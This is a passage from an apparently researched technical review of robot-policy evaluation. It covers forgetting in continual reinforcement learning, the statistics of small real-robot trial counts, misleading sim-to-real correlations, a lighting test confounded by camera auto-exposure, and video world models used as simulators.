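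Agents trained in the ordinary way forgot more when the goal stayed the same than when it changed. The final averages were almost equal, so the agents had probably scored higher on the visual tasks initially and had more to lose. (This assumes that the averages are final scores. The paper's formula averages over the whole run, but the results for new goals are too high for that, because agents scored close to zero on tasks they had not yet trained on.) Even so, new textures and enemies were enough to erase a skill that the agent still needed.

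The sequence doesn't show which visual factor harmed performance, because several can change between tasks. One task also adds obstacles that block the agent's way, so the change isn't only visual. *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments* (2020) comes closer to a single-factor design. It uses one object-collecting task and changes only the light, textures and objects.

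Tomilin and colleagues also looked for loss of plasticity. They ran soft actor-critic through the same tasks ten times, and it learned each one as well the last time as the first. This does not contradict the results for the ant, because each task got only a million steps in total and soft actor-critic has a larger replay buffer than PPO. Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to matter most for agents with little or no replay.

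Every agent in the COOM table was told which task it was performing and had a separate output for each. When Tomilin and colleagues gave the network a single output for all tasks, every method did worse. A floor that gradually gets wetter gives the agent no task label. Meinert and colleagues criticise continual-learning benchmarks for supplying task labels or boundaries and for resetting the world after each episode. They also object that researchers often choose an algorithm's settings by looking at complete training runs, which an agent with only one life could not do.

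### Do large pretrained models forget less?

Most of these experiments used small networks that started from random weights. The networks for the ant and the rotated poles had 256 units per layer, and CRoSS used 100 for its wheeled robot. Two studies from 2026 found much less forgetting in vision-language-action models. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), one of these models learned robot tasks one after another by reinforcement learning, with no special protection for the old ones. It forgot little and kept its zero-shot generalisation.

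*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studies imitation learning on the LIBERO tasks, with the model rehearsing a small number of stored samples from earlier tasks. The pretrained models resisted forgetting. To test whether pretraining was the reason, the researchers compared the pretrained robot model π0 with a version that starts from a vision-language model and one that starts from random weights.

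It is too early to conclude that such robots can safely keep learning as their surroundings change. The LIBERO tasks differ in their objects, layouts and goals, while a robot at work may have to keep one skill as the light fades or its gripper wears. In CRoSS, too, the agents still did well on the first task after five tasks, but severe losses appeared later in the sequence of 150.

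## Can a measured drop be trusted, and does it hold on real robots?

Someone has to reset the scene after every real-robot trial, so published success rates often come from only a few dozen trials. In Factor World's real-robot tests, success fell to 45.8% (11 of 24 trials) when the camera pose changed and to 52.8% (19 of 36) when the table had a new texture. Xie and colleagues ran 12 trials with each of two new camera poses and three new textures, which is too few to tell which change does more harm.

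### What a few dozen trials can show

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p. In n independent trials, the observed rate p̂ will usually differ from p by chance. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that it contains p in about 95% of experiments. The Wilson interval suits small samples. With z = 1.96, its ends are

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

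This gives intervals of 28 to 65% for the new camera poses and 37 to 68% for the new textures. Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, so calculating an interval for the difference itself is better. The policy did 7 points better with new textures, and the interval for that difference runs from 18 points worse to 30 points better. An experimenter would need about 800 trials per factor to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points. At a minute per trial, testing both factors would take about 27 hours.

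We can be more confident that moving the camera hurt performance. If the 91.7% score in the unchanged setting represents 11 successes in 12 trials, the drop is 46 percentage points, with an interval from 13 to 65. A true drop of zero is very unlikely, but the size of the drop remains highly uncertain.

Even these intervals are too narrow for a claim about camera poses in general, because they cover only the two poses in the test. If an experimenter picks m settings at random and runs k trials in each, the variance of the average success rate is

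B/m + W/(m·k),

where B is the variance of the true success rate between settings and W is the average variance of a single trial within a setting. Suppose half of all camera poses leave a policy with a 90% chance of success and the other half with 10%. Then B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. Twelve trials at each of two poses give a standard error of 29 points, whereas one trial at each of 24 poses gives 10 points.

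Running each variant only once therefore estimates the average well. Ma and colleagues ran ABot-M0 once on each of the 10,030 variants of LIBERO-Plus, and its 80.0% success rate has a margin of error of only about 0.8 points. A single run is weak evidence about any particular variant, though, because a policy may fail once where it usually succeeds. The margin also excludes differences between training runs and any effect of choosing which saved version of an agent to report. KAGE-Bench, for example, reports the best one.

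### Points, weights and ranges

Some disagreements about the size of a drop come from how researchers calculate it. In *ROBOSNAP*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained the robot model π0.5 on real demonstrations alone or on a mixture of real and simulated ones, then tested it on a real robot under six changes. They report that the mixture reduced the "relative" degradation from 13% to 8%. In their table, average success fell from 32.7% to 19.4% with real demonstrations alone and from 41.7% to 33.2% with the mixture, so the reported figures are percentage points. As a share of each policy's score before the changes, the drops are 41% and 20%. The mixture therefore reduced the drop by about a third in percentage points and by half in relative terms.

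An overall score also depends on how much weight each factor gets. LIBERO-Plus weights every variant equally, so a factor with more variants has more influence. If its seven groups of factors had equal weight instead, OpenVLA-OFT's score would rise from 69.6% to 71.4%. The difference is small because the groups are fairly similar in size. If half the variants had moved the camera, the same policy would have scored about 65%.

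A benchmark may also test some factors over more severe ranges than others, as in the Distracting Control Suite. *Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests policies that control simulated robot hands in 30 tasks, such as turning a tap or folding a pair of glasses. Its lighting test changes the lamps' intensity by at most 30%. Its spatial test moves objects by up to 1.5 times the offsets used in collecting the demonstrations. A lower score in the spatial test may therefore come from its wider range.

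### Giving every policy the same episodes

Chance affects a comparison between two policies less when both face the same episodes. In Evo-DexBench, each policy attempts every task 100 times, with 20 attempts in the unchanged scene and 20 each with a change of camera, lighting, physics or object position. Cheng and colleagues use three scene layouts and five random seeds per changed condition. Every policy gets the same sequence of conditions, seeds, layouts and resets, so none scores higher because it drew easier scenes.

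The gain comes from looking at the episodes where the policies differ. Suppose two policies, A and B, attempt the same 100 episodes:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 35 |

A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%. If these were two unrelated sets of 100 episodes, the interval for the difference would run from −4 to +24 points, so B might be the better policy. With paired episodes, only the 20 disagreements matter. If b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, here 15 and 5, the standard error of the difference is

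√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 4.4 points instead of 7. The interval then runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points, all of it in A's favour.

Cheng and colleagues test the policies on a shared schedule but compute each policy's interval separately, so their error bars can overlap even when a paired comparison would show a clear difference. They say the shared schedule means that score differences come from the policy. That is true of the particular networks they tested, but they trained each method with only one seed, so the differences may not reflect the methods themselves.

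The benchmark pairs different policies. To measure a factor's effect, an experimenter would instead pair runs of the same policy with and without the change, as in the tests of the wheeled robot in a hundred rooms.

### What R² = 0.614 means in THE COLOSSEUM

Running more simulated episodes measures a drop in simulation more precisely, but it cannot show that a real robot would suffer the same drop. To compare the two, Pumacay and colleagues recreated four tasks from THE COLOSSEUM with a real arm and 3D-printed objects: putting a ring on a peg, sliding a block, scooping with a spatula and setting up a chess piece. They trained one PerAct model on real demonstrations and another in simulation, then tested each in the setting where it was trained, with three runs of ten episodes per condition. When no factor was changed, the two models' success rates differed by 6.67 points.

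Across the changed conditions, the reported R² was 0.614, meaning that a straight-line fit on one set of numbers accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. Calculated for each factor separately, R² ranged from 0.46 to 0.52 for the colour of the handled object, the table texture and the camera pose, and from 0.74 to 0.94 for seven others, including distractors and lighting.

The numbers they correlated were success rates, not drops. Tasks that are hard in simulation tend to be hard in reality too, which produces a correlation whatever the factor does. An invented example shows how misleading this can be:

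| Task | Unchanged, in both worlds | Changed, simulated | Changed, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The simulated and real success rates after the change give R² = 0.85, higher than the real study's overall figure. Yet the simulated drops are 10, 0, 10 and 0 points and the real ones are 0, 10, 0 and 10, so the simulator gets the drop wrong on every task.

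The R² value for each single factor is also based on only four points, since its chart shows one run for each of four tasks. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would give an R² of 0.74 or more about one time in seven. Any one of the seven values could therefore be that high by chance, though it is unlikely that all seven are.

For PerAct and these four tasks, conditions with low success in simulation tended to have low success in reality, so the simulator is useful for deciding what to test first on the robot. The figure does not justify subtracting a simulated drop from a real robot's baseline. It also does not show that a policy's simulated score predicts that same policy's real score, because the simulated and real models were trained on different data. Nor does it cover friction or mass, which the real set-up that Pumacay and colleagues describe did not vary.

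The real trials by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check on another simulated ranking. With π0.5 trained on real demonstrations alone, average success over ten tasks changed as follows:

| Condition | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32.7% |
| Different background objects | 29.0% |
| New lighting | 26.3% |
| New table texture | 25.7% |
| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 16.7% |
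| Camera moved | 13.3% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 5.7% |

Each rate comes from 300 trials, so the margins of error are about 3 to 5 points. The two worst changes, starting pose and camera, are also the two worst on average in LIBERO-Plus, although LIBERO-Plus used a different robot, different tasks and different ranges. The order of lighting and table texture could easily be due to chance.

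### An 11.5-fold drop in room light

A real-robot test can also fail to change the factor the experimenter meant to change. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of four policies, ACT, SmolVLA, Diffusion Policy and π0.5, all trained on the same 50 demonstrations. Each ran on a low-cost robot arm with a fixed front camera and a wrist camera. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones.

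Each policy attempted ten fixed ball positions in normal light one day and in low light the next, for 80 runs in total. To lower the light, Cowling switched off the lamps and screened the windows.

| | Training recordings | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the workspace | about 500 lux | 519 lux | 45 lux |
| Brightness of front images, from 0 to 255 | 157.7 | 161.3 | 155.9 |
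| Brightness of wrist images | 163.3 | 161.6 | 130.4 |
| Successes | | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

Success changed by −2.5 points, with an interval from −23 to +19, and no policy gained or lost more than one success in ten. This is not evidence that the four policies are robust to darkness, because the images they received darkened much less than the room did. According to the two rows on brightness, the front images were only 3% darker and the wrist images 19% darker. Pixel values are not proportional to light, and after correcting for this Cowling estimates that the images recorded 7% and 38% less light, while the light reaching the cameras had fallen by about 90%.

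The most likely reason is that both cameras were set to adjust their exposure and white balance automatically. Cowling read these settings only after the experiment and ran no comparison with fixed exposure, so this explanation is an inference, though a strong one. The front camera's images in low light closely matched the colours of the training recordings, while those in normal light were warmer and 47% more saturated. Normal light was supposed to be the unchanged condition, and the light meter gave nearly the same reading as during training, yet its colours were further from the training recordings than those in low light.

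The experiment has other limits. Changing the light also changed its colour and direction, the two conditions were tested on different days, and the person who placed the ball and scored the runs knew which condition was being tested. Cowling estimates a 2.4% probability that the true drop is 20 points or more, but a 19% probability that it is 10 points or more. SmolVLA succeeded only twice in normal light, so its success rate had little room to fall.

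Because of an operator error, Diffusion Policy repeated its ten low-light positions ten minutes later, which provided a useful control. It succeeded seven times in each round, but the outcomes agreed at only six of the ten positions, and 5.8 would be expected if the rounds were unrelated. Pairing trials by position helps only if the same start tends to produce the same result, and the repeat showed little sign of that. Outcomes matched more often between the two lighting conditions, at 29 of 40 positions across the four policies against 23.6 expected by chance, so the position did make some difference.

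A factor has to be measured in the input the agent receives. On a real robot, light reaches the policy through the camera, which is part of the observation function and can cancel much of a change in the room's lighting. In a simulator, changing a lamp usually alters the rendered image directly. Cowling suggests that this difference may partly explain why lighting is among the most damaging factors in THE COLOSSEUM but among the milder ones on Xie and colleagues' real robot.

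The right test depends on the question. To find out whether a particular robot arm will keep working at dusk, the experimenter should dim the room and leave the camera settings unchanged. To find out whether the policy itself can cope with dark images, the experimenter has to lock the exposure at its training setting. In both cases, Cowling recommends reporting the camera settings and comparing the images with the training recordings.

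### Copies of real scenes and learned video models

Recent benchmarks try to make simulated tests more realistic by copying a particular place. Zhang and colleagues' RoboSnap builds a simulated scene from one photograph. It makes a 3D model of each object, adjusts the objects until they neither float nor overlap, and adds the background as a separate layer that nothing can touch. A vision-language model estimates friction and mass, so a test that changes them starts from unmeasured values. *PolaRiS* (2025) uses a short video scan instead of a photograph.

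In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) also matched the arm's movement, adjusting the friction and inertia of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed recorded movements of the real one. They then compared three policies in simulation and on the real robot, changing one factor at a time. This is the most direct check of single-factor tests in this group. In *RoboLab*, Yang and colleagues compared their simulated scores with the same policies' ratings on RoboArena, a shared benchmark on real robots, rather than copying a real scene.

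A video model can replace the physics simulator. It receives the first camera images and the robot's next movements, and predicts what the cameras will show. The policy chooses its next movements from those predicted images, and the cycle repeats. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object to pick up to scenes, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests another video model, HF-WM, against real sessions with six policies.

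These studies usually report the Pearson correlation r, whose square is R² for a straight-line fit. Many also report the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy or condition i, this metric takes the largest difference in real performance, |R_i − R_j|, between i and any j that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to i. It then averages these values over all i. The MMRV is zero when the simulator's ranking matches the real one.

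| Test environment | Comparison with real robots | Scenes changed on purpose? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Three policies, seven tasks, nearly 800 pairs of runs | Yes, five factors | Correlated for every factor (p < 0.001) |
| RoboSnap | π0.5 on ten tasks | No | r = 0.887, MMRV = 0.0066 |
| RoboLab | Four policies | No | r = 0.68, same order |
| Veo | One policy under four changes | Yes | r = 0.86, MMRV = 0.06 |
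| HF-WM | Six policies, 90 sessions each | No | r = 0.983, MMRV = 0.002 |

Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated even when the simulated drops are the wrong size. If simulated success always equals a + b × real success, the correlation r is 1 for any positive b, but every simulated drop is b times the real one. For example, two RoboSnap tasks had real success rates of 50.0% and 23.3%, a difference of 27 points, but their simulated rates were 73.3% and 13.3%, a difference of 60 points.

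The predicted success rates are also biased, and in different directions. Veo's were lower than the real ones, whereas both video models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) reports underestimates for familiar actions and overestimates for unfamiliar ones. If a changed scene leads a policy into unfamiliar actions, a model with this last bias will make the drop look too small even when it ranks the policies correctly.

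Several of the figures are based on few data points. Veo correctly predicted that the soft toys would do the least harm, the cloth more and the new object the most. But with only four conditions, unrelated numbers would show a correlation of at least 0.86, positive or negative, about one time in seven. Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match like RoboLab's would occur by chance one time in 24.

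The highest correlation, HF-WM's, comes from an easier test. The model received each session's first image and the policy's action sequence, so the policy did not have to respond to generated images. The result shows that HF-WM can predict what a series of movements will achieve, but not that it can predict how a policy would react to a new tablecloth. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, adds that agreement depends on which policies are compared. A model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error in the video.

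Video models also make it hard to change one factor alone. Sedlacek and colleagues point out that these models offer no precise control over an object's mass or the lighting. The replay check is also impossible because there is no latent state to compare. In one Veo video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which tests a video model with new container colours, foods and table textures, cautions that reproducing recorded runs accurately does not make a model fit to evaluate policies. *SC3-Eval* (2026) is more controlled. It keeps the objects and the workspace the same, changes only which object belongs where, and starts the real and generated runs from matched positions.

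Matched runs can also correct a biased simulator. Sedlacek and colleagues mention SureSim, a method that combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. A simple version of the idea estimates real success under one condition as

(average simulated success over many starts) + (average of real minus simulated success over the matched starts).

Doing this with and without the change gives a corrected drop. How much the correction helps depends on how often the robot and the simulator get the same result from the same start. Suppose that, in 50 matched starts, the robot succeeds and the simulator fails in 9, and the reverse happens in 2. The correction is then +14 points, with a standard error of 6.3 points. If the robot succeeded 28 times, its 50 trials alone would give a success rate with a standard error of 7.0 points, so thousands of simulated runs would have added very little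 precision. When a robot's own results vary as much as Diffusion Policy's did in Cowling's accidental repeat, even a perfect simulator would often get a different result from the robot on a single run.
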